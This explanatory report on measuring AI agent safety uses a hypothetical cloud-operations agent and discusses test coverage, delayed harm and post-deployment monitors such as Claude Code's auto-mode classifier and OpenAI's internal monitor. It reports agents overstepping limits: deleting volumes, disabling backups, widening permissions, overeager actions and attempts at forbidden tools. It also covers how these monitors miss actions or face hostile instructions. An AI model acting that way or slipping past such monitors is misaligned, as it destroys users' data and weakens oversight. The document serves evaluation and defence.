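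An attempt here is one try at one stage. If every ticket gave the cloud agent one attempt, it would make 10 attempts in less than two hours and 169 in little more than a day. Whether failures erase progress matters more as the number of attempts grows. To show that the chance of completing four stages is at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, the company would need about 1,200 clean tests if failures erase progress, and about 16 million if they don't. Making failures erase progress, for example by giving each ticket a fresh session and expiring its tokens, would cost far less than running the extra tests.

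All these figures depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which is that the agent's chance of passing a stage in real use, whatever it has seen and done before, never exceeds its chance from the prepared state. The tests don't measure whether this is true. Yue's test inbox was in effect a prepared state, but the real inbox was larger, and its size triggered compaction. An agent that reached the third stage by itself would also have a history that might affect what it does next, such as its own reasons for using the token.

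A shared cause can also make the assumption false. Suppose a faulty setting, present in 1% of sessions, lets the agent pass two stages that it otherwise always fails. Testing the stages separately would give a 1% pass rate for each, and multiplying the rates gives 1 in 10,000. The true chance of passing both is 1%, because the same sessions pass both stages. The calculation also assumes that the testers have identified the only route to the harm, but an access token with too many permissions could let the agent skip a stage.

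### Harm that appears after the test

Even a full-length test can end before harm appears. Statisticians call an outcome censored when observation stops before the event has had time to happen. If a ticket shows no harm after one day, its outcome is censored, because the company knows only that any harm will appear later.

Suppose harm takes 30 days on average to appear, with an exponentially distributed delay, meaning that harm still hidden is equally likely to surface on any given day. Then:

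**Share of harm seen = 1 − e^(−days watched / average delay)**

After one day, the company sees about 3% of the harm. Its 500 clean tests put an upper bound of 0.6% on the rate of harm. Dividing that bound by the share of harm seen, as with any check that misses some harm, raises it to about 18%.

| Days watched after each test | Share of harm seen | Upper bound from 500 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
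| 1 | 3.3% | 18% |
| 7 | 21% | 2.9% |
| 30 | 63% | 0.9% |
| 90 | 95% | 0.6% |

Production records have the same problem, because harm from recent tickets has had less time to appear. If the company reviews 4,000 clean tickets spread evenly over the past four weeks, they provide only as much evidence as about 1,400 fully observed ones. Watching a replica for 90 days may not help much either. A disabled backup, for example, does no visible damage until something needs restoring, which may never happen in an idle replica.

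The company also has to know the average delay, which it can't learn from a clean record. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, collected 212 pairs of changes to open-source projects in which the later change fixed a defect that the earlier one had introduced. The median gap between the two changes was 88 days, the mean 158 and the longest 1,215. The true delays are probably longer, because the study could include only defects that someone had found and fixed within a five-year window. If the average delay is 158 days and the company watches for only one day, the bound calculated from 500 clean tests rises to about 95%, so the tests provide almost no information.

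Patel and colleagues also show how to test for delayed defects without waiting for them to appear. They gave 11 models the original programming tasks, then ran the tests that developers had written for the later fixes. On average, the agents completed 60.7% of the tasks, but only 14.8% without the later defect. When the researchers told the models about the defect, the average resolve rate was 91.2%. The study used only tasks in which human developers had missed a defect, so the results don't show how often ordinary changes contain one.

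The cloud company could do the same with its past incidents. Having had a backup disabled, it could check at the end of every episode that all backup jobs are still running. It would then catch the next such failure in seconds instead of a month. Checks like this work only for delayed harms the company already knows about.

Short delays can also make a score wrong. In *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) replayed fixed tool calls in which a service applied a change up to a quarter of a second after acknowledging it. Scoring the system as soon as the agent stopped gave the wrong result in all 150 delayed cases. They added the delays themselves, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is. They recommend marking an outcome as unresolved until every operation that could change it has finished or can no longer take effect. If the cloud company holds deletions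 for 48 hours, it shouldn't count a ticket as clean while a deletion is pending.

### Harm that accumulates

Neither waiting nor checking each ticket would catch the slowly widening permissions. A reviewer could correctly approve every ticket and still miss the problem. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, treats the episode as the typical unit of harm in high-risk fields. That suits a wrong deletion, but the permissions widen over many episodes.

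Runs that share a system also aren't independent trials. In another of Casheekar and Tangirala's experiments, pairs of runs used the same service, and the first run's delayed change altered the second run's result in 150 of 200 pairs. Giving each run its own storage, or waiting for the change to take effect before resetting the service, reduced this to zero. Casheekar and Tangirala recommend modelling the connection between runs that remain linked, or treating the group as one larger unit.

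By that standard, the cloud company's 52,000 tickets a year count as one observation of its permission system. If the year passes without a disaster, the upper bound on the yearly chance of a disaster is still 95%. One observation a year is too few for counting disasters to be useful, so the company should take a weekly measurement of something that changes gradually, such as how many accounts can delete a backup.

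The company also needs a baseline for its measurements. A comparison group is better than the year before the agent arrived, because the company may have grown or changed its software since then. The company could divide its customers at random into 40 groups and, for six months, have the agent handle tickets for 20 of them and staff handle the rest. Suppose the average number of accounts that can delete a backup rises from 10 to 16 in the agent's groups and from 10 to 14 in the others. About two of the six extra accounts are then due to the agent, and the other four would probably have appeared anyway. SRE-Marathon's runs without an agent serve the same purpose over 90 minutes.

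The groups must have separate permissions for this to work. If one set of permissions covers every customer, a change the agent makes for one group also affects the groups that staff look after, and the comparison will understate the agent's effect.

A replica can speed this up if the testers don't reset it after each episode. Most replica tests do, which erases the changes that accumulate. The company could instead feed 1,000 tickets to one replica in sequence and inspect the permissions at the end. If it did this 20 times and the agent's account never gained access to the backups, the upper bound on the chance of that happening would still be 14% per 1,000 tickets, even after 20,000 tickets of testing. But the runs would show how quickly permissions widen. If the agent's account typically gained a new deletion right every 200 tickets, or about five a week, the company would know to review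 permissions weekly rather than yearly.

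## Coverage: which situations have been tested

Coverage is the share of relevant situations that evaluators have tested, and it depends on how they divide those situations into classes. Suppose the cloud-operations company sorts its tickets into 25 types. Running 10,000 tests on full-disk tickets alone would cover one type, or 4%, while running 25 tests, one for each type, would cover 100%.

The company needs both wide coverage and a large sample. If all 10,000 full-disk tests are clean, the upper bound on the rate of harm for that type is 0.03%, but the company has no evidence about the other 24 types. If it instead runs one test of each type and all 25 are clean, the upper bound on the average rate of harm across the types is 11%.

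### Ways to divide an agent's work

Evaluators can divide an agent's situations in at least six ways, each with its own gaps:

| Division | Example classes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and arguments | Resizing a volume; deleting a volume | Whether the volume is in use |
| Permission levels | A token for one customer; a token for all customers | Tokens the agent finds for itself |
| System states | Backup present; backup missing | How the system got into that state |
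| Orderings of actions | Check, then delete; delete, then check | Which volume each action affected |
| Faults present | Storage service times out; it returns half a list | Mistakes the agent makes when nothing is broken |
| User intents | Free some space; migrate a database | What the agent does to carry out the request |

*Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) combines coverage of tools and permissions for systems in which several agents pass work to each other. The items to cover are every agent, every tool an agent may use, every tool it must not use and every permitted handover. An airline help desk with three agents and two tools has 13 items, and ten multi-agent systems had 403 in total.

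A language model then wrote requests meant to trigger each item, with up to five attempts per item. The requests triggered 45 of 65 permitted tool uses and 31 of 41 handovers. Most of the items they missed involved tools reachable only through several handovers, or agents with overlapping roles. The paper counts a ban on using a tool as covered only if the record contains evidence that something tested the ban, such as a refusal or an attempted call, and not merely because the agent didn't use the tool.

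*Skill Coverage* (2026) divides situations by the written rules in an agent's instructions. For each rule, a model checks whether a trajectory met the condition under which the rule applies, citing evidence such as a tool call or a changed file. This can reveal rules that no test has triggered, but not rules missing from the instructions.

Sequences of tool calls are the hardest to cover because there are so many. With 12 tools, an agent can make 1,728 sequences of three calls and 248,832 of five. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) still lists criteria for adequate coverage of trajectories as an open problem.

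Situations in the same class can also turn out differently, because each action changes the system that the agent sees next. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that two prompts that appear to belong to the same class may not produce the same behaviour.

### Choosing tests from real use

An operational profile is the distribution of tasks, users and system states that the agent encounters in real use. The cloud company can estimate the agent's profile from last year's 52,000 tickets. If it draws tests at random from those tickets, most tests will cover common situations, and the test failure rate will estimate the failure rate in production.

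The drawback is that rare situations get very few tests. If 1% of tickets are database migrations, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten. The company could instead run 600 tests on migrations and 400 on everything else, then weight each group's results by its share of tickets in the profile. If 6 of the 600 migrations destroy data and none of the other tests do, the estimated rate is 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000 tickets.

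### Estimating the share of unseen situations

A profile based on past tickets will leave out some situations. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the share of future work that falls into classes missing from a sample:

**Share in unseen classes ≈ number of classes seen exactly once / sample size**

Suppose the company draws 1,000 tickets at random, and 40 of them belong to classes seen exactly once. The estimate is 40/1,000, so about 4% of future tickets, or 40 a week, will belong to classes the sample doesn't contain.

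We can see why by setting aside one of the 1,000 tickets at random and treating it as the next to arrive. Its class is missing from the other 999 only if no other ticket belongs to that class, which is true of 40 of the 1,000 tickets.

The answer depends heavily on the division. The same 1,000 tickets might give these results:

| Division | Classes seen | Classes seen once | Estimated share of future tickets in unseen classes |
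|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket type | 25 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Ticket type and system state | 180 | 40 | 4% |
| Ticket type, system state and order of tool calls | 520 | 310 | 31% |

None of these figures is a rate of harm, because the agent may handle most unfamiliar tickets well. The last row also depends on the agent. A new model may call tools in a different order, so the company would have to recalculate that row after an upgrade.

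*AgentAssay* (2026) estimates how many different sequences of actions exist, including those nobody has seen. It uses a formula from ecology, where researchers estimate the number of species in a forest from those they have caught once or twice:

**Total classes ≈ classes seen + (classes seen once)² / (2 × classes seen twice)**

If 90 of the 520 classes in the last row appeared exactly twice, the estimated total is 520 + 310²/180, or about 1,054. The sample then covers 49% of the classes but about 69% of the work, because the missing classes are mostly rare. Ecologists treat the formula as a lower bound, so the sample probably covers less than 49% of the classes. An open-ended agent may have infinitely many possible sequences.

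### "Blind-Spot Mass" and a purchasing log

If an agent fails once in 50 attempts at a class of situations, testing it on one example is hardly better than testing it on none. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) therefore estimate the share of future situations that will fall into classes with fewer than a chosen number of examples. They tested the measure on motion data from wearable devices and on 275 hospital admissions, not on AI agents. In both datasets, about 95% of the data fell into classes with fewer than five examples.

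They take this match as evidence that the problem is general, but the evidence is weak because they divided the wearable data especially finely for this comparison. In another set of wearable data, the blind-spot mass rose as they increased the number of classes from 14 to 44 and then 78. Their published results also leave out classes that never appeared, because they use the observed share of each class instead of the Good–Turing estimate.

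Two of the same researchers later studied something closer to an agent's work. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, used a multinational company's log of 251,734 purchasing cases, with about 1.6 million recorded steps. They measured the share of steps in classes with fewer than 1,000 examples:

| What defines a situation | Number of situations | Share in rarely seen situations | Share in rarely seen pairs of situation and next action |
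|---|---|---|---|
| Current activity | 42 | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| Activity, item type, invoice checks, value, and whether a person or system acted | 668 | 4.6% | 12.5% |

The last column matters most for an agent because it has to choose an action as well as recognise a situation. A log may contain many examples of a full disk but very few in which someone responded by deleting a volume.

A case also needs adequate coverage at every step. Pal and Bhattacharya set a rule for when an agent could work without a person, based on the number of past examples, how predictable the next step was and the money involved. Under one version of the rule, 72% of steps qualified, but only 50% of cases qualified at every step. Their simulated agent chose the most common next step in the log. A language model might do something no employee had done, so coverage estimated from the log could be too high.

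### Covering combinations of factors

Suppose the cloud company describes each test by ten factors, such as ticket type, backup status and token permissions, with four possible values each. There are 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations. Even at $1 per episode, the lower end of the fees in Incident-Arena, testing every combination once would cost over a million dollars.

Combinatorial testing covers every combination of a few factors instead of every combination of all ten. In pairwise testing, every value of each factor appears at least once with every value of every other factor. A smaller example with three two-valued factors has eight combinations, but four tests cover all the pairs:

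| Test | Backup | Volume | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Present | Unused | Narrow |
| 2 | Present | In use | Broad |
| 3 | Missing | Unused | Broad |
| 4 | Missing | In use | Narrow |

Ten factors with four values each form 45 pairs of factors. Each pair has 16 combinations of values, which makes 720 combinations in total. One test covers 45 of these, so the company needs at least 16 tests. It needs no more than 45, because Bryce, Lei and colleagues report that 45 tests can cover every pair even for 20 factors with five values each. NIST, the US standards institute, notes in its guide to these sets of tests that the exact minimum is often unknown.

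The company can also measure the coverage of the tests it already has. *NISTIR 7878* describes how to calculate the share of combinations that any set of tests covers, even if they were written for another purpose. If the company's 500 tests include 612 of the 720 pairs, pairwise coverage is 85%, and the list of missing pairs shows which tests to add.

The evidence for this shortcut comes from studies of conventional software. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors caused most failures and that nearly all involved no more than six. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that various studies found pairwise testing could identify 50% to 97% of faults. They also describe a medical device fault that appeared only when four conditions were true, including that 31 days had elapsed.

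None of the four tests in the table combines a missing backup, a volume in use and a broad token, the most dangerous of the eight combinations. NIST recommends covering combinations of four to six factors for very strong assurance. With four values per factor, that takes at least 256 tests for four factors and 4,096 for six.

These findings only partly apply to agents. A conventional program usually fails every time the conditions for a fault occur, so one test of each combination is enough. An agent may fail in only 1% of runs under identical conditions. Ruling out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes 299 runs without a failure, so 45 tests would require 13,455 runs.

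Order and history are a bigger problem. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) argued that covering combinations of a few factors could be as good as testing everything, provided that the software's behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. An agent's behaviour often does depend on them. Summer Yue's agent had a rule in its history from the start but lost it during compaction, and no list of the inbox's current settings would have shown that the rule was gone.

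### Searching for failures

In a directed search, evaluators use the results of earlier tests to look for failures more efficiently than random sampling would. One method is to mutate scenarios. The company could take a ticket the agent handled safely, remove the backup or add a second volume with a similar name, and keep any change that brought the agent closer to deleting the wrong volume. It would then mutate the new version.

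Adaptive stress testing, which engineers developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, uses a learning algorithm to do this. The algorithm controls disturbances in a simulator, such as delayed or missing responses, and earns a reward for causing a failure. The reward is larger if the disturbances are likely to occur in reality. For the cloud agent, the algorithm might learn that a timeout just after a backup check leads to a wrong deletion.

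Another model can also do the searching. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, built such an auditor, called SafeAudit, to look for gaps in existing safety benchmarks:

1. A model lists sequences of tool calls that could go wrong, for example because the agent acts on an ambiguous search result or an outdated account number.
2. It turns each sequence into tests with different users and requests. The users aren't trying to cause harm.
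3. A model extracts a safety rule from each case in an existing benchmark. The researchers cut these down to a short set that still prevents the benchmark's unsafe behaviour, and add the set to the agent's instructions.
4. They count the new tests that still end unsafely, according to a model judge. These are the cases the benchmark is supposed to have missed.

More than 20% of the generated tests still ended unsafely, across three benchmarks. In some of these tests, the agent may have broken a rule that does cover the situation, so the failure would not show a gap in the benchmark. This is more likely because the main experiment used small, old models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B.

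Kahani and Bagherzadeh searched for attempts to use forbidden tools and found at least one for 23 of 248 bans (9%). In one case, a request for recent viral posts led a social-media agent to try a web search it wasn't allowed to make. One system accounted for 132 of the bans but only 6 of the 23 with an attempt. Excluding that system, the figure is 15%.

Neither the 9% nor the 20% is a failure rate in production. Evaluators can't work out from a search how often a failure will happen unless they know how likely each scenario was to appear in the search and in production. Suppose a search of 1,000 scenarios finds 30 in which the cloud agent destroys data. The company now knows that its agent can do this, and how. But the search favoured dangerous scenarios, so the production rate might be one in a thousand tickets or one in ten million. Importance sampling can estimate that rate from deliberately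 skewed tests by using both probabilities to correct for the skew, but a model asked to invent troublesome tickets doesn't supply them.

An unsuccessful search is also hard to interpret. Kahani and Bagherzadeh found no attempts at forbidden actions in four of their ten systems, and warn that this doesn't guarantee safety. They tried at most five times per ban and used GPT-4.1-mini both to write the requests and to run the agents. A stronger model might have written requests that led the agents to attempt a forbidden action.

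### ClawProBench's runtime coverage

*ClawProBench* (Xiao, 2026) tests the general-purpose agent OpenClaw on 102 scenarios. Sixty-six involve files in a workspace, and the other 36 test eight built-in functions between them, including the browser, memory, messages and scheduled jobs. Xiao measures "runtime coverage" by counting the scenarios that use each function. For example, 17 use messages and three use the directory. The counts total 74, so each of the 36 scenarios uses about two functions on average.

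Scores averaged 0.52 out of 1 on the built-in functions and 0.64 on workspace tasks, so workspace tests alone would have missed the weaker performance on built-in functions. However, the grader may also check one group more strictly than the other. A count of scenarios shows that the tests used a function, but not which system states they included or what the agent had done beforehand.

ClawProBench records the order of an agent's actions but grades it only where a scenario requires a particular order, such as getting approval before acting. In other scenarios, an agent can reach the right result by another route. This is a sensible way to grade success, but it can't detect a dangerous ordering that the designer didn't anticipate.

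Xiao also chose a separate, fixed set of 68 workspace scenarios for repeated tests, favouring those on which models' results differed. Xiao calls it a stress set, not a probability sample of workplace requests, so an agent that fails 40% of these scenarios might fail far more or far less often in an actual office.

### Testing the parts around the model

Structural testing examines an agent's components and how they interact, as well as its final result. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how BMW and Amazon Web Services do this with three techniques. Traces record each tool call and model response. Mocks replace a component with a stand-in that gives scripted replies. Assertions automatically check that a trace contains what it should.

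In one test, a mock replaces the model for the first part of a conversation with a driver. The real model then takes over, and the test checks that it books the right appointment for fitting winter tyres. Another test checks that an agent investigating cloud incidents reads the system's architecture before its logs, because several services produce similar error messages.

Mocks let developers test rare situations without waiting for them to occur. The cloud company could replace the model with a script that requests the deletion of a volume that has no backup, then check that the harness refuses. This test wouldn't show how often the real model makes such requests.

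Kohl and colleagues report that their tests covered 96% of the statements and branches (alternative paths) in 136 statements of the driver assistant's agent code. This figure doesn't measure how much of the model's possible behaviour the tests exercised. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence for the method's benefits is qualitative.

Most agents have much lower coverage, even of their code. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined the developers' own tests for ten popular open-source agents. On average, the tests ran 49% of the lines and 37% of the branches. The researchers then planted small faults in the code that handles the model's output, and the tests caught only 34% of them. About 38% were in code that no test ran, and another 26% were in code that the tests ran without detecting the fault.

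Running a line of code is a much weaker test than checking that it did the right thing. Kimi Code, a coding agent, had the best tests, which ran 93% of the lines that handle the model's output but missed 29% of the planted faults.

Gaps in testing were largest where behaviour depends on history. In a sample of 700 decision points, tests had tried every outcome for 38% of those that handle tool requests, but only 14% of those that coordinate the agent's work and 18% of those that recover from errors. Xiong and colleagues suggest that tool requests are easier to test because they follow a fixed format, whereas testers have to recreate a whole history to reach the other decision points.

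Better coverage revealed faults. The researchers built a tool that writes tests for this code, and it found 122 bugs in the agents, 88 of them previously unknown. Its tests detected only 43 of 250 past bugs in the agents, though the best existing tool detected two.

### Whether high coverage supports a safety claim

Suppose the cloud company reports that its tests covered all 12 of its agent's tools, every system state on its list and every pair of tools used one after the other, and that no customer lost data. One tool checks that a volume has a backup, another removes old backups to save space, and a third deletes volumes. The tests included these three sequences, all of which ended safely:

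- The agent checked a backup, then deleted the volume.
- It checked a backup, then removed older ones.
- It removed old backups, then deleted an abandoned volume.

In production, a customer's only backup is an old one. The agent checks that the backup exists, removes it to free space, and then deletes the volume, so the customer's data is lost. The tests had covered each tool, the starting state, and both pairs of consecutive actions, but not all three actions in that order on the same volume.

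The company can infer safety from coverage only if two further premises hold. The classes must reflect every condition that affects whether harm occurs, and the company must run enough tests in each class to detect an unacceptable failure rate. The first premise is false in the example because the company's classes don't record what the agent did two steps earlier. Even if the classes were divided perfectly, the company could easily run too few tests to detect an agent that fails in 1% of runs.

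History can be one of the factors. The company could add "has the agent removed a backup during this ticket?" and test both answers with every backup state and every tool. This would catch the failure and is a good use of combinatorial testing, but the company has to know that this part of the history matters. It could learn that from a past accident or a directed search, though neither would rule out other dangerous orderings.

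Low coverage is therefore stronger evidence against a safety claim than high coverage is in favour of one. If no test has included a request to delete a volume without a backup, a clean record gives almost no evidence of how the agent would respond to one. Passing many such tests would rule out frequent failure only in that case.

The company can also reduce the number of situations it has to test. The gate that blocks the deletion of a volume without a verified backup would stop the final step in the example, whatever the agent had done earlier, if it checks for the backup at the moment of deletion. Testers could use a mock to send the gate deletion requests in every backup state, which is far easier than covering 248,832 sequences of five calls. The results would apply only to deletions that pass through the gate, so the company would still have to look for tokens that let the agent bypass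 it.

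## Monitoring agents after deployment

Customers will send the cloud-operations agent tickets unlike any in its tests, so the company has to keep monitoring it after deployment. A monitor can measure how often harm occurs or stop a particular action.

A monitor used only for measurement can review the whole episode after it ends, including what happened to the data. It can miss half of all harmful events, as long as the company knows roughly what share it misses. A monitor used to block harmful actions has to flag them before they take effect, and any miss may lose a customer's data. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a review half an hour later could have counted it but not prevented it.

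Intervention also makes measurement harder. When a gate blocks a deletion, nobody finds out whether the deletion would have destroyed any data. The company should therefore record every blocked call and have someone check what the targeted volume held.

### What a monitor can watch

| What to watch | Harm it can reveal | How soon | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | A destructive or forbidden command | Before it takes effect, if a gate holds the call | Whether a routine-looking command is harmful in this case |
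| Resulting system state | Missing backups, wider permissions, altered records | Seconds later, or at the next scheduled check | Damage in places that no check covers |
| Service measures, such as errors and delays | Outages and slowdowns | Minutes | Loss of data that nobody is using |
| Reasoning text | A plan to break a rule, or a false belief about a volume | Sometimes before the action | Anything the model doesn't write down |
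| User reports | Losses and wrong results that no automatic check covers | Hours to months | Harm that customers haven't noticed |

The disabled backup job shows why the company needs more than one kind of monitoring. The tool call that disabled the job appears in the log immediately but looks like ordinary maintenance, and service measures would stay normal. Unless the company checked the system state, it might not learn of the problem until a disk failed.

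### Claude Code's auto mode

The most detailed public evaluation of a gate concerns Claude Code, which used to ask users by default to approve each command or file change. They approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate that makes the decision for them:

1. The harness allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later.
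2. Other actions go to a classifier, which in the original version was the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. It gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action, under instructions to err towards blocking.
3. If the answer is to block, the same model considers the action again with written reasoning, and may allow it.
4. If the model still blocks the action, the agent receives a refusal with the reason and can try something safer. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and asks the user.

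The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own comments or the tools' outputs. Anthropic removed the comments so that the agent couldn't argue the classifier into a bad decision, and the outputs because they might contain hostile instructions. Including both made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

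This design has a drawback for an agent like the cloud company's. If a tool's output shows that a volume has no backup, the classifier never receives that output, so the gate would have to check for a backup itself. Anthropic has since added a similar check for code, which gives the classifier the current state of the project's files before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work.

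Anthropic tested the gate on three sets of actions:

| | False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full gate | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate represents about nine of 52 actions. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%, so a cautious company should allow for the gate missing nearly a third of such actions.

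The true rate could be even higher, because the 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and these may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user, for example, asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change but never mentioned overwriting its history. The cloud company's customers write similar requests, such as "Free up some space", which might or might not cover deleting a disk that nobody has used for a year.

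### The August 2026 figures

Anthropic published newer results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) on 7 August, a week before auto mode became the default for new sessions on most plans.

| Measure | Auto mode | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands blocked in a study of 1,053 paid testers | 89% | 13.6% by the testers |
| Flagged real sessions with serious harm the user hadn't asked for | 2.4% | 6.3% with manual approval |
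| Synthetic attacks missed | 7% | 12% before Anthropic strengthened the gate |

In the study, a research vendor replaced one permission request in each tester's session with a dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 of 1,053 sessions, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands. Testers became less careful, refusing about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more permission requests. They were working in a test environment, though, and might have paid more attention to their own projects.

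The gate caught 89% of the commands in the study, compared with 83% of the overeager actions earlier, but this doesn't show that it has improved. The study used clearly dangerous commands, whereas many of the earlier misses depended on whether the user had consented. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the gate is better than asking people to approve everything, but notes that 11% of the commands still got through and asks for more independent confirmation.

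The comparison of real sessions is harder to interpret because its percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Anthropic looked only at sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data, and had a model grade the harm. If the pipeline flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions, the ranking would reverse, with serious harm in about 63 per million manual sessions and 72 per million auto mode sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

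The safety company Apollo Research gave Anthropic a set of successful synthetic attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them. Apollo then tested the classifier on attacks Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of those it would previously have missed, which is good evidence that the improvement extended beyond the attacks Apollo had shared. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

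Another firm, Trajectory Labs, hid hostile instructions in material the agent would read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded under auto mode. But even without the gate, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the test mostly measured the models' own resistance and is very weak evidence of what the gate adds.

Anthropic didn't publish a new false-alarm rate, and figures from customers don't provide one. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a refusal, and presents this as evidence that the gate works. It may be, but false alarms alone could produce that figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call, a session of 26 harmless calls would have a 10% chance of at least one refusal.

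Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That describes most of what the cloud-operations agent does.

### Why most flags are false alarms

When dangerous actions are rare, even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% can produce far more false alarms than correct flags. If the cloud agent makes about 20 tool calls per ticket, it makes roughly a million a year. Suppose 100 of them are dangerous. At the earlier rates, the gate would catch 83 and miss 17. It would also flag 0.4% of the other 999,900 calls, or about 4,000. Only 83 of about 4,083 flags, or 2%, would be for dangerous calls.

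The share depends mainly on how common dangerous actions are:

| Dangerous calls per million | Caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 4,000 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% |

A monitor therefore looks worse when its agent becomes safer. If the company retrains the agent and dangerous calls fall from 1,000 per million to 100, the share of flags that reviewers confirm as real will drop from 17% to 2%, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

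Whether 4,000 false alarms matter depends on what happens after a flag. In auto mode, the agent usually tries another route, so a false alarm causes one retry. If a person spends ten minutes on each flag, the 4,083 flags take about 680 hours a year. Reviewers who find nothing wrong in 49 flags out of 50 may also start to approve flagged actions by habit, as the paid testers apparently did.

Anthropic accepts more misses from the full gate to reduce false alarms. The first answer alone would catch about 93 of the 100 dangerous calls, ten more than the full gate, but it would raise about 85,000 false alarms.

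### Correcting a flag rate for the monitor's errors

A company that wants to know how often its agent attempts something dangerous can't simply report the share of calls its monitor flags. Some flags are false alarms, and some dangerous calls have no flag:

**Flag rate = d × c + (1 − d) × f**

Here *d* is the share of calls that are dangerous, *c* is the share of dangerous calls that the monitor catches, and *f* is its false-alarm rate. Solving for *d* gives a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists developed for screening tests:

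**d = (flag rate − f) / (c − f)**

If the monitor flags 0.410% of calls, catches 83% of dangerous ones and has a false-alarm rate of 0.400%, then *d*, the share of calls that are dangerous, is 0.010% divided by 82.6%, or about 0.012% (121 calls in a million). But if the false-alarm rate is really 0.405%, *d* halves to about 0.006%, and if it is 0.410%, *d* is zero.

The false-alarm rate isn't known precisely enough to work out from the flag rate how many calls are dangerous. Anthropic's 0.4% comes from about 40 false alarms in 10,000 calls, which gives a 95% interval of 0.29% to 0.54%. If 0.410% of calls are flagged, the number of dangerous calls could be between zero and about 1,500 in a million. Estimating the false-alarm rate to within 0.005 percentage points would take about six million calls that someone had confirmed were harmless.

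Checking the flags by hand gives a much better estimate of the number of dangerous calls. If staff review all 4,083 flags and confirm 83 as dangerous, the company no longer needs to know the false-alarm rate. It can divide 83 by the share of dangerous calls the monitor catches, 83%, to get an estimate of 100. Even if the miss rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%, the estimate stays between 91 and 119.

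Correction can't help if the monitor flags nothing, because the formula then gives an estimate of zero or less. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines the automatic gate on a food-ordering agent for a Singapore coffee brand. The gate passed all 100 conversations in one set of simulated orders, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in that set.

In 125 of 220 conversations, the model judge behind this gate wrote a note about a possible bug. But the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, and no software connected it to the judge's notes or scores. The judge also had only three categories to score, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about unconfirmed orders and wrong carts under "brand voice". The cloud company could find a fault like this quickly by sending its monitor a few known violations and checking that each produces an alert.

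### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

OpenAI's system for its internal coding agents mainly measured and investigated misbehaviour instead of blocking it. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reported in March that the system had run for five months:

| Feature | OpenAI's account in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monitor | GPT-5.4 Thinking, which reads the whole conversation, including tool calls and the agent's reasoning |
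| Coverage | All but a very small share of traffic, under 0.1% |
| Review time | Within 30 minutes of the end of a session |
| Trajectories monitored | Tens of millions |
| Moderate-severity alerts | About 1,000, many from OpenAI's own deliberate tests |
| Highest-severity alerts from real conversations | None |

Top-severity events may have occurred even though the monitor raised no top-severity alerts. If it detects half of these events, the absence of alerts is consistent with up to about six of them at 95% confidence. If it detects one in ten, the limit rises to about 30. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour the monitor missed in real traffic, so outsiders can't tell which detection rate is closer to the truth. The monitor may also have detected a top-severity event but graded it as moderate.

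OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others they hadn't. This is encouraging, but employees probably report the cases that are easiest to notice. A monitor could catch all of those and still miss subtler ones.

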